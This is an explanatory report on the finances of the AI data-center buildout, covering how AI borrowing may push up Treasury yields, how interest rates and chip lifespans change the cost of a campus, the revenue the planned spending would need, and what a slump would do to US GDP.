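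Private loans also add interest-rate risk, but less visibly than bonds. Private credit funds usually lend at a floating rate, which changes with short-term interest rates, but the owner of a data center wants fixed payments for years. So the owner signs a swap with a bank, paying a fixed rate and receiving a floating one that covers the interest on the loan. Whoever ends up on the other side of the swap receives fixed payments for years, as a bondholder does, and takes on the same risk. Market participants told the Dallas economists that these swaps may have added the equivalent of $50 billion or more of 10-year bonds in the last quarter of 2025. If that pace continued for a year, the swaps would add more than half as much risk as the bonds.

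In the bond market, AI companies may also take the place of banks and other financial firms, which sold about 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025. Banks prefer floating rates, so they usually use swaps to exchange their fixed payments for floating ones, which cancels out the interest-rate risk that their bonds add. If investors buy a bond from Meta instead of one from a bank, the amount of debt is the same, but the market has more interest-rate risk to absorb. De Vere and colleagues call this conceivable but don't estimate its size.

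The economists found signs of AI borrowing in market prices. Extra Treasury borrowing should make 30-year Treasuries cheaper relative to swaps, while a wave of swaps tied to data centers should make them more expensive. Both should raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year yields. The economists compared these gaps with the term premium, the extra return investors want for tying up their money for years. The gap between 10-year and 30-year yields had become more sensitive to the term premium on all three measures they tried. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive on two measures and slightly more sensitive on the third. AI borrowing would produce roughly this pattern, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how much AI has added to yields.

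The Fed's bond purchases offer a rough guide to how much AI borrowing raises interest rates. The Fed takes interest-rate risk out of the market when it buys bonds, so its purchases should have the opposite effect. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, said studies estimated that a $600 billion purchase of Treasuries had lowered 10-year yields by 0.15 to 0.45 percentage points. If we adjust for the smaller economy of that time and the shorter bonds the Fed bought, a year of AI bonds on the scale the Dallas economists describe would raise yields by roughly 0.05 to 0.2 points. The effect would grow if companies kept borrowing this much every year, and investors who expect them to may already be demanding higher yields.

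### What else raised yields in 2026?

The 10-year Treasury yield reached 5.04% on 15 September, its highest since July 2007. Global Times' *US 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) linked the rise to energy prices, the war against Iran, government spending and the prospect of further rate increases by the Fed. Traders put the chance of a Fed rate increase that week at 92%.

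Yields then climbed further, passing 5.32% during trading on 14 October after the government published September's inflation figures, according to Business Today's *India’s 10 year bond yield may rise to 7.6%* (2026). Consumer prices had risen 0.6% in a month and 3.7% in a year, both more than forecasters expected. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Falls Nine Basis Points to 5.10%* (2026) reported that gasoline, up 9.1%, accounted for over half of the monthly increase.

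The spike lasted only hours, and the yield ended the day at 5.19%, slightly lower than the day before, according to 中财网's *CPI超预期叠加油价高企 美债收益率日内多数冲高回落* (2026). Traders still increased their bets that the Fed would raise rates three more times by the end of 2027. The Treasury's official daily reading had been higher on 5 October, at 5.31%, and fell to 5.09% by 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026).

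Yields have stayed near 5% since then. October's inflation was also higher than expected, and by 12 November investors had fully priced in a December rate increase, according to Kaufman (2026) in *Hot Inflation Sends the 10 Year Back Above 5%*. The 10-year yield dipped below 5% later that month. It rose again on strong jobs data at the start of December, as Once (2026) reported in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, and closed at 5.01% on 4 December.

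Oil can't be the whole explanation. Brent crude fell from $115 a barrel in October to below $100 after the US midterm elections, yet yields were still about 5% a month later. Cheaper oil takes time to reach consumer prices, though, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Expected inflation doesn't seem to explain the rise in yields either, at least over ten years. Vizer (2026), in *10-Year Treasury Yield History*, compares ordinary Treasuries with government bonds whose value rises with prices. The 5.01% yield consists of 2.11% for expected inflation and a real yield, the return above inflation, of 2.90%. The real yield accounts for all of the 10-year yield's 0.90-point rise over the past year. Investors apparently believe the Fed will get inflation under control by keeping interest rates high.

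We would expect real yields to rise if AI companies were competing with everyone else for money. Large government deficits and higher Fed rates would have the same effect, so the figure can't separate these three causes.

### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, blames AI for much of the rise in Treasury yields. Heavy corporate borrowing would normally widen the spread, the extra yield that companies pay over Treasuries. But by August spreads had barely moved, and Treasury yields had risen instead. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) reports that Yardeni called this "a classic crowding-out effect". Over the previous 12 months, private foreign investors had bought a net $390 billion of US corporate bonds and a net $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds.

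This is suggestive, but spreads would also hold steady if the Fed or the deficit pushed up Treasury yields and corporate yields followed. Axios itself gives the most weight to the government's growing debt. Government borrowing costs had also risen in most other G7 countries.

Over periods of 20 days or more, spreads on hyperscalers' bonds tend to move before long-term real interest rates do, according to a Lloyds Bank note quoted by Pound Sterling Live. This should happen if AI borrowing drives rates, but it could also happen if spreads and rates respond to the same news and spreads respond faster.

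The bond manager PIMCO, one of the lenders to Meta's Hyperion data center, is more skeptical. In *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield*, Karoui used a statistical model to divide the 10-year yield into the short-term rates that investors expect the Fed to set and the term premium. Between 27 February, just before the Iran conflict, and 27 May, the yield rose by 0.51 percentage points. Expected Fed rates accounted for 0.38 points of the rise and the term premium for 0.13. The three effects the Dallas economists described would mostly appear in the term premium. Even if AI caused all of the increase in the term premium, it would explain only about a quarter of the rise in the yield.

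But AI may have contributed to the other three-quarters as well. Data center construction competes for workers, electricity and equipment, which can raise prices and lead the Fed to set higher rates. In October, Boston Fed president Susan Collins said she expected the prices of data center materials, among other things, to keep rising quickly, though she blamed energy costs. Liberty Street Economics describes an AI investment boom that lifts the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Karoui's calculation would count all of these effects as expected Fed policy. His figures also end in May, months before yields peaked.

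The pressure on interest rates could ease as hyperscalers' spreads widen. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that wider spreads make the companies' bonds less like Treasuries, so the two compete less directly. Wider spreads also give the companies a reason to borrow less. The easing would be limited, because a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars has to find the money somewhere.

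The fund's first claim is therefore reasonable, since IANS reported it as saying only that borrowing was putting pressure on yields. AI bonds probably account for 5% to 25% of the past year's 0.90-point rise in yields. The share would be larger if the building boom has also raised the neutral rate, but that effect is much harder to measure.

### What do AI companies pay to borrow?

Highly rated companies still pay little more than the government to borrow. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco, reports in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that their average spread over Treasuries was just under 0.8 percentage points in late November. With Treasuries at 5%, that means borrowing at about 5.8%. Weaker companies pay far more. *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the spread on bonds rated CCC, close to the bottom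 of the scale, passed 12 points that month. Investment-grade spreads rose by only 0.11 points while US share prices fell by nearly 10%.

Investors are more cautious about AI than the average suggests. By September, they were bidding eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial companies but were wary of AI-related bonds, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). Karoui finds that hyperscalers sold more than 30% of the year's 30-year investment-grade bonds up to late May, compared with 13% of the 10-year bonds. Spreads on hyperscalers' longest bonds widened, while other companies' spreads did not.

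Oracle has had the most trouble. In June, insuring $10 million of its debt against default cost about $150,000 a year, up from around $30,000 twelve months earlier. That increase of 1.2 percentage points is larger than the past year's rise in the 10-year Treasury yield, and it reflects worries about Oracle's own debt.

### What would higher rates do to the cost of a campus?

A hypothetical calculation based on Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus can show how much interest rates matter. It assumes the owner borrows the full cost and repays it in equal yearly payments, over five years for the $5.6 billion of IT equipment and 25 years for the $2.6 billion of buildings and power. It leaves out electricity, wages and profit, and assumes the equipment is worth nothing at the end.

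At 6% interest, the owner pays $1.33 billion a year for the equipment and $0.20 billion for the buildings and power, a total of $1.53 billion. At 8%, the total is $1.65 billion, about 7% more.

The increase is small because the equipment loan is short, so interest has little time to build up. About four-fifths of each year's payment repays the original cost, which doesn't depend on the interest rate. The debt on the buildings lasts 25 years, so the same change raises their yearly payment by 20%.

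The next table shows the yearly cost for different equipment lifespans, assuming the owner has to repay the equipment's cost within that time.

| Useful life of the IT equipment | At 6% interest | At 8% interest | At 10% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.34 billion | $1.45 billion | $1.57 billion |
| 5 years | $1.53 billion | $1.65 billion | $1.76 billion |
| 4 years | $1.82 billion | $1.93 billion | $2.05 billion |

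At a 6% interest rate, shortening the useful life by one year raises the yearly cost by 19%, from $1.53 billion to $1.82 billion. The interest rate would have to rise to about 11% to increase the cost by the same amount.

For the campus as a whole, how quickly the chips become obsolete probably matters more than interest rates. A two-point increase in rates would be more than twice the past year's rise in the 10-year yield, and that rise alone would add only about 3% to the cost of the campus. Estimates of the chips' useful life run from four to six years, so a one-year difference is realistic.

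Chips rarely lose all their value at once, so a company can reduce its loss by moving older ones to less demanding work or selling them. A campus that is short of electricity may still have to replace older chips early.

### Why the hyperscalers can absorb higher rates

Hyperscalers borrow only part of the cost of their data centers. Brill calculates that their debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. An extra percentage point of interest on that amount would cost less than $4 billion a year, about 0.5% of the $790 billion that analysts expect them to spend on capex in 2026. Much of the debt also has a rate fixed for decades (Alphabet sold a 100-year bond in British pounds in February), so a rise in yields affects only new borrowing.

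They will need to borrow more. Brill expects their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capex, to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027 and become positive again by 2029. Borrowing that $200 billion at 7% instead of 6% would add $2 billion a year in interest, too little to change whether they build.

Brill, whose employer may own the bonds he discusses, finds it reassuring that the companies' yearly earnings have grown by $323 billion since the end of 2024, almost as much as their debt. But he uses EBITDA, which measures earnings before interest, tax and the declining value of equipment. If a company has to replace its chips after five years, EBITDA leaves out that large cost. The companies can still afford the interest by any reasonable measure, but the comparison makes them look safer than they are.

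Estimates of how much hyperscalers borrow also vary. Brill counts about $229 billion of bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in 2026, including those in foreign currencies, and says that Microsoft sold none. Hepp estimates $520 billion for hyperscalers' bonds, more than twice as much. If Hepp is right, the extra interest would be larger, but a rise of one percentage point would still add only $5.2 billion a year.

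Higher rates could also influence hyperscalers through their share prices. Investors used to treat a larger spending plan as a sign of future growth, but according to Brill, they now pay more attention to its effect on cash flow and debt. A chief executive who can easily afford the interest may still cut spending if shareholders object, though most shareholders would object to disappointing AI revenue before they objected to rates rising another percentage point. The fund's second claim also starts from doubts about AI revenue.

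### Which projects are more exposed?

A developer that rents buildings to a hyperscaler is more vulnerable to higher interest rates, because its costs are mostly long-term debt. A rise in rates does no immediate harm if the loan has a fixed rate and lasts as long as the planned leases, as Hyperion's does.

Many other developers must refinance much sooner. Fortune reported in December 2025 that data centers then under construction would need refinancing in three to five years, and that less credit might be available by then. If Van Nieuwerburgh's projection is right, the industry would also need to borrow heavily for new projects during that period, from late 2028 to late 2030.

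Suppose a developer borrows 90% of the $2.6 billion cost of the illustrative campus's buildings and power, at 6% interest on a 25-year repayment schedule. Its loan payments are $183 million a year, and its income from rent is 1.15 times that, or $211 million, the same ratio as Hyperion's. After five years, it still owes $2.1 billion and has to refinance. At 8%, repaying that over the remaining 20 years costs $214 million a year, slightly more than the rent.

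The table compares this developer with others that receive the same rent but borrowed less.

| Share of the cost borrowed | Rent divided by loan payments at 6% | After refinancing at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.07 | 1.77 |
| 75% | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 1.15 | 0.98 |

A two-percentage-point rise in interest rates adds 7% to the cost of a whole campus. That increase has little effect on a developer that borrowed half the money, but it leaves the most indebted developer unable to pay.

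In practice, a lender would probably not refinance the whole $2.1 billion. If it also required rent to be 1.15 times the loan payments, it would lend only about $1.8 billion at 8%. The owners would have to find the other $300 million, which is more than the $260 million they had first put in. They might instead sell the building or let the lender take it.

Lenders can also make projects harder to finance without raising the interest rate. Brill says they increasingly want faster repayment and want to finance completed projects rather than ones under construction. Repaying the $2.6 billion over 15 years instead of 25 would raise the yearly payment by 32% at 6% interest, more than raising the rate to 8% would. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, published by the Bank for International Settlements in March, reports that banks provide funding lines to many of the special-purpose vehicles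 involved. Refinancing problems in those vehicles could therefore spread to banks.

Specialist AI cloud firms face both high interest rates and chips that become obsolete. PREA Quarterly puts the borrowing costs of companies such as CoreWeave at 14% to 17%. At 15%, the illustrative campus would cost $2.07 billion a year, 35% more than at 6%. A fall in Treasury yields would help these companies only slightly, because most of the interest they pay compensates lenders for risk.

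Much of that risk comes from the chips. Mansabdar writes in *Making AI Equitable Requires Markets and Governments to Share the Gains* that some bonds from CoreWeave's special-purpose vehicles yield about 15% because the debt lasts longer than the chips' useful life. Lenders charge more when they expect the chips to lose value before the loan ends, so part of these borrowers' interest cost reflects obsolescence. Chipmakers' guarantees can reduce the risk. According to Chicago Booth, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, in a $6.3 billion deal that lasts until early 2032.

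Higher rates would mainly stop projects that haven't started. Once a company has paid for a data center, it makes sense to keep running it as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff and maintenance, even if the original investors lose their money. A developer that hasn't ordered the equipment can still cancel the project.

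## How much revenue would the spending need?

If companies finish the 183 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh projects, the new data centers will have to earn about $1.4 trillion a year to pay for their buildings and equipment. AI now brings in perhaps $120 billion to $240 billion a year, roughly enough to pay for what companies have built in the past two years. To pay for everything they plan to build, revenue would have to grow by 34% to 51% a year until 2032.

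### The yearly bill

The $1.4 trillion is based on the illustrative 200 MW campus, which costs its owner $1.53 billion a year, or $7.7 billion per gigawatt, if the interest rate is 6% and the computers last five years. This leaves out electricity, staff and profit. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | $1.4 trillion |
| 50 GW of the 183 GW slips past 2032 | $1.0 trillion |
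| IT equipment costs 20% less | $1.2 trillion |
| Chips last six years instead of five | $1.2 trillion |
| Customers also pay for electricity, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour | $1.5 trillion |
| Cost per gigawatt rises 4% a year, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes | $1.6 trillion |
| Investors require 15% a year instead of 6% | $1.9 trillion |

Nobody owes most of this money yet. If revenue disappoints, companies can build less, and the bill shrinks with every campus they cancel.

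Some of the return may also never be reported as AI revenue. Meta uses much of its computing to choose posts and advertisements, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 26% higher than a year earlier. That increase comes to about $53 billion a year, but outsiders can't tell how much of it AI produced.

However, data center owners receive only part of what customers pay for AI. If an AI developer spends 70 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and the rest on researchers, marketing and other costs, customers would have to pay $2 trillion for data center owners to receive $1.4 trillion.

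Other estimates are of a similar size. The consulting firm Bain estimated that about $2 trillion in new annual AI revenue would be needed by 2030, according to interest.co.nz. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital devised a rule of thumb that doubles the cost of data centers to allow for the profit margin their users would need. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026) updates this rule with the $700 billion or more that the four largest spenders planned for 2026, which gives $1.4 trillion. This figure matches the campus calculation only by coincidence, because it covers one year's worldwide spending by four companies.

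A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) put the required revenue at 3% or more of US GDP and called that "a high bar". The $1.4 trillion would be about 3.5% of GDP in 2032. But American data centers serve customers worldwide, so comparing the revenue with US GDP makes the target look harder to reach than it is.

The $1.4 trillion target equals the yearly output of eight million office workers, if each produces $175,000. To meet it, AI would have to do that much extra work and its sellers would have to capture the full value. If customers kept half the value, AI would have to do the work of 16 million workers.

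### What AI earns now

The clearest figures come from OpenAI and Anthropic, because selling AI is their main business.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $68 billion (third quarter, multiplied by four) |
| Operating loss in the latest reported quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

TechSpot put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion and its operating loss at $20.9 billion. Revenue has grown a lot since then, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that it stayed near $50 billion a year through October and November, about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has about $130 billion left, so it isn't about to run out.

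Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company blamed the loss mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, it made a profit of 15% of revenue.

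Anthropic's much larger net loss is weak evidence about demand. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements.

The two companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf and OpenAI doesn't. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that a figure of about $70 billion circulated for OpenAI in September because investors had tried to count its revenue the way Anthropic does. "Annualized" revenue is also a loose measure, because it assumes that a recent period's sales will continue at the same rate for a year. Forlini notes that the period can be as short as a day.

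OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $118 billion a year, which is the bottom of the range for AI revenue. We can estimate the top from cloud spending. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). If AI caused the entire increase, it added about $240 billion a year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out AI sales from before the increase and includes growth in ordinary cloud services.

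The same method gives a rough estimate for data centers that already exist or are nearly finished. The five hyperscalers will have spent about $1.2 trillion on capex in 2025 and 2026. If the yearly cost of those assets is the same share of their price as for the illustrative campus, they need to earn about $220 billion a year. Leaving out the quarter or so that isn't for AI reduces this to roughly $170 billion, which is within the range of current AI revenue. This comparison makes the companies' position look a little better than it is, because revenue also has to pay for electricity and staff, but many of the buildings haven't opened yet and so aren't earning anything.

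The gap could widen quickly. If the hyperscalers spend the $1.2 trillion that analysts expect in 2027 and the share going to AI stays the same, that year's spending would add another $170 billion to the yearly bill. AI revenue would have to roughly double to keep up.

### Cloud companies' sales and orders

The three largest cloud businesses are growing fast, and each has signed contracts for several years of sales. The order figures in the table come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

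| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth in a year | Signed orders at the end of September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $677 billion, for all of Microsoft's commercial products |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $561 billion |

Google Cloud is due to deliver just over 55% of its orders within two years. It therefore already has orders for about $154 billion a year, more than its current sales of $123 billion a year. All three companies said they couldn't add capacity as fast as customers were signing up for it.

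They are also very profitable. AWS had an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion. But it spent $51.1 billion on capex in the same quarter, more than its revenue, and most of that cost will be deducted from its profits in later quarters. If AWS spent at this rate for a year and spread the cost of computers over five years and of buildings over 30, its costs would rise by about $7.5 billion a quarter. If sales didn't grow, its profit would fall by about two-fifths. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, expects sales to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would easily cover the added costs.

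The orders depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of computing contracts signed by OpenAI and $672 billion by Anthropic. OpenAI's contracts equal almost 15 years of its current revenue and Anthropic's equal about ten, though both totals include optional amounts that the companies may never use.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the computing, but only as they deliver the capacity. OpenAI has published no comparable filing, and AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. An order from either company is good evidence that it expects to have customers, but those customers haven't signed contracts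 yet.

### Where the same dollar counts twice

Adding AI companies' revenue to cloud companies' revenue overstates demand. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 for computing. Together, the two companies report $160 of revenue, but the law firm has spent only $100.

Investment can also turn into revenue without any outside customer. More than $10 billion of OpenAI's research and development costs in 2025 were for services from Microsoft, one of its main investors, according to RTTNews. When a cloud company invests $10 in an AI developer that spends it on that company's cloud services, the cloud company reports $10 of sales that it effectively funded itself. Chipmakers do something similar when they invest in developers that buy their chips.

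These arrangements probably account for only a small part of cloud revenue. If OpenAI spent all of the $45 billion it expects to use up in 2026 at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that would be about a tenth of their cloud businesses' combined annualized sales of $440 billion. Those sales have risen by about $157 billion a year since the third quarter of 2025, and $45 billion would be 29% of that growth. Most of the growth therefore seems to come from customers' money, but a loss of confidence among AI investors would noticeably slow it.

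### What the spending implies about companies' expectations

Another approach is to assume that the companies are investing rationally and work out what they must expect. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) does this with a model of an economy divided into an AI sector and everything else. Companies in the model keep adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to justify its cost. If AI becomes more productive, more equipment is worth buying, so the size of a spending surge can be used to infer how much more productive the companies think AI has become.

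The calculation starts from 2022, when the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capex. The model assumes that this only replaced worn-out equipment and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the companies must have owned about $620 billion of it. Actual and forecast spending from 2024 through 2027 totals $2.45 trillion. After wear over those four years, this would raise the stock to about $1.67 trillion, 2.7 times the original amount. In the model, the ideal stock rises in line with productivity, so the companies must believe that the AI sector has become 2.7 times as productive.

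With Visible Alpha's more recent spending totals, the same formula gives about 2.8.

Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want a real return of 15% a year. Each $100 of AI equipment has to earn $40 a year, $25 to replace the equipment and $15 for investors. The illustrative campus has to earn only about $19 a year per $100, because its buildings last for decades and its owner pays 6%. The 2.7 doesn't depend on the required return, as long as that return stays the same throughout the boom.

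In the model, the AI sector's annual output rises by about $1.5 trillion, from $870 billion before the boom to $2.34 trillion once companies have installed the equipment. That increase would have to come far sooner than 2032. The sector includes the hyperscalers' existing cloud businesses, so the $2.34 trillion isn't comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales. But the increase alone is several times current AI revenue.

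The outcome after 2027 depends on further breakthroughs. In the model, another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of occurring in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of the economy | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion a year |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1.2 trillion a year |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3.2 trillion a year |

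The 3.6% estimate requires investment to average about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032. If AI doesn't improve again on this scale, investment in the model falls to $441 billion a year, roughly 1% of GDP. Under the model, then, Van Nieuwerburgh's projection needs at least one more leap in productivity. The 50% probabilities don't measure how likely that is, because Wachter and Wachter chose them to represent complete uncertainty.

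The study is also a poor guide to whether the revenue will come. It infers expectations from spending, so if managers are too optimistic, its results will reflect that optimism. The study acknowledges that if the boom doesn't materialize, the buildout will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history". It contrasts its results with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise economy-wide productivity by only about 0.7% in ten years.

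### Are the companies overspending to beat one another?

Companies can have good reasons to spend more in total than their industry can earn back. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion in profit, the winner takes everything, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each company's best strategy is to spend $16 billion for a one-in-five chance, which is worth $20 billion on average. Together they spend $80 billion, even if $30 billion of data centers would be enough to serve the market. A company that cut back alone would lose more in expected profit than it saved.

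*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, builds a more detailed model of such a contest and fits it to company accounts and published deals. It finds that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times that level if customers don't buy much more AI when prices fall. Borrowing makes the outcome worse, because companies that fail have to sell specialized equipment when few others want it. If Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6% of GDP included the same excess, the efficient level would be 2.4% of GDP in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

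Wachter and Wachter anticipate this objection and repeat their calculation for each company, assuming it will be the only survivor. The implied improvement in productivity is 2.0 times for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. They conclude that every company must expect a large gain. But Oracle might reasonably expect to grow by taking customers from Amazon while Amazon reasonably expects the reverse, and they can't both be right.

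Profit margins should eventually show which explanation is better. If companies have built too much, they will cut prices to fill their data centers. That hasn't happened in the cloud business, where Google's operating margin rose from 24% to 36% in a year. AI developers are under more pressure. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or 3.5% of its third-quarter revenue. The Taipei Times commentary predicted this pressure, because customers want to be able to switch between providers and bargain for lower prices.

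However, present shortages are weak evidence against overbuilding. Most of the planned capacity hasn't opened, and an industry can be short of data centers in 2026 and have far too many in 2030. The racing explanation could also hold even if AI succeeds, because companies could overspend by half on an extremely useful technology.

### Will customers buy enough?

AI models improved quickly in 2026, and many more people used them. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made more advanced coding and professional work possible with a cheaper tier of models, according to Sacra. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, up from 1 billion two months earlier.

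More users don't always mean more revenue. OpenAI's sales were flat in October and November, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending. OpenAI's $50 billion a year is about $42 per weekly user. At that rate, reaching $1.4 trillion would take 33 billion users, so most of the money has to come from businesses. The plateau may be specific to OpenAI, since early testers disliked its new model and rivals have been gaining customers. It would be much more worrying if Anthropic and Google stopped growing too.

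Falling prices make the revenue target both harder and easier to reach. In September, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A developer selling answers of the same quality would need to sell about 13 times as many each year as the year before to keep its revenue steady.

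Van Nieuwerburgh expects cheaper computing to raise total use. In Xu's transcript of the Brookings interview, Klein gives an example from banking. A bank let customers check their balances online and expected to save money on its call centers. Each online lookup cost less than a phone call, but customers checked so often that the total cost went up.

So far, AI revenue fits this pattern. Anthropic's sales rose twelvefold in a year while competition was pushing prices down. But its models also got much better, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from lower prices. Customers who pay for better models may not buy 13 times as much AI of the old quality when it becomes cheap.

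Businesses' profits are the strongest reason for doubt. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, and the share hadn't risen. AI may still be useful to the other 63%, because companies often adopt a new technology years before they reorganize their work to benefit from it. They may also be passing the savings on to customers. But a company that sees no gain is unlikely to increase its AI budget by a third or more every year until 2032.

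If customers do lose patience, AI developers could lose revenue quickly. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text and other data its models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by use can usually cut their spending within weeks. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due within 12 months, which is slightly more than its current annualized revenue.

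## What would a fall in AI spending do to the US economy, and would India gain?

If AI investment fell back to its old trend and the related stock market gains disappeared, US growth would probably be about half a percentage point lower in the first year. That wouldn't cause a recession by itself. Foreign investors bought a record amount of Indian shares in November 2026 as AI shares fell, which fits SBI Mutual Fund's argument. But a serious crash would probably hurt India too, at least at first.

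### Why imported chips add little to GDP

An imported server counts as investment, but statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If an American company pays $4 million for a rack of GPUs assembled in Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $4 million and GDP doesn't change.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) puts the imported share at close to 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and about 10% for construction. The table applies these shares to Van Nieuwerburgh's illustrative campus, treating all its IT equipment as computers.

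| Part of the campus | Cost | Imported | Produced in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Buildings and power | $2.6 billion | $0.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.9 billion |

Canceling orders for racks would mostly hurt foreign factories, while canceling buildings would mostly hurt American builders. Companies put up the buildings before they install the racks, so if they stopped starting new campuses but finished the ones under way, American construction would shrink while chip imports continued. The early part of a slump could therefore hit the United States harder than one would expect from the average import share.

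Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that US server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier, with Mexico and Vietnam the main suppliers. In the US national accounts, technology investment appeared to add more than one percentage point to growth in the first quarter, but it added about 0.3 points after they subtracted imports.

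| Quarter of 2025 | GDP growth, annual rate | Added by technology investment, after imports | Added by consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | -0.6% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third | 4.3% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

They put technology's average contribution at around 20% of growth, although the rounded figures in the table give about 15%. By either figure, consumers contributed much more.

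The boom may have added somewhat more to US output than the table shows. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has them made in Asia, so part of the price of an imported rack is profit for an American company. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics may not fully record such profits as exports of services. If they don't, a slump would also reduce output by more.

### Furman's simulation

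Furman published his estimate on 9 November, the same day as the IANS story about the fund. He compared the actual economy with one that had no AI boom, using FRB/US, a model of 284 equations that the Federal Reserve's staff have used for forecasting since 1996.

Spending on data centers, computers and communications equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Much of that would have happened anyway, so Furman counted only spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He assumed 75% of it went to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers.

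The model then calculates how the rest of the economy responds. Builders and electricians spend their extra wages, which raises GDP further. But the Fed reacts to stronger demand and higher inflation by raising interest rates, which slows housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. The two responses roughly cancel out, and GDP ends up about 0.3% higher.

The stock market has added about as much again, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

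| Case in Furman's simulation | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Building only, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | -0.1 points |
| Building and stock market gains, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | -0.3 points |
| Building only, if the extra spending stays at 1.6% of GDP, by the end of 2028 | +0.45% | -0.25 points |
| Building only, if it keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP a year, by the end of 2028 | +0.7% | -0.35 points |

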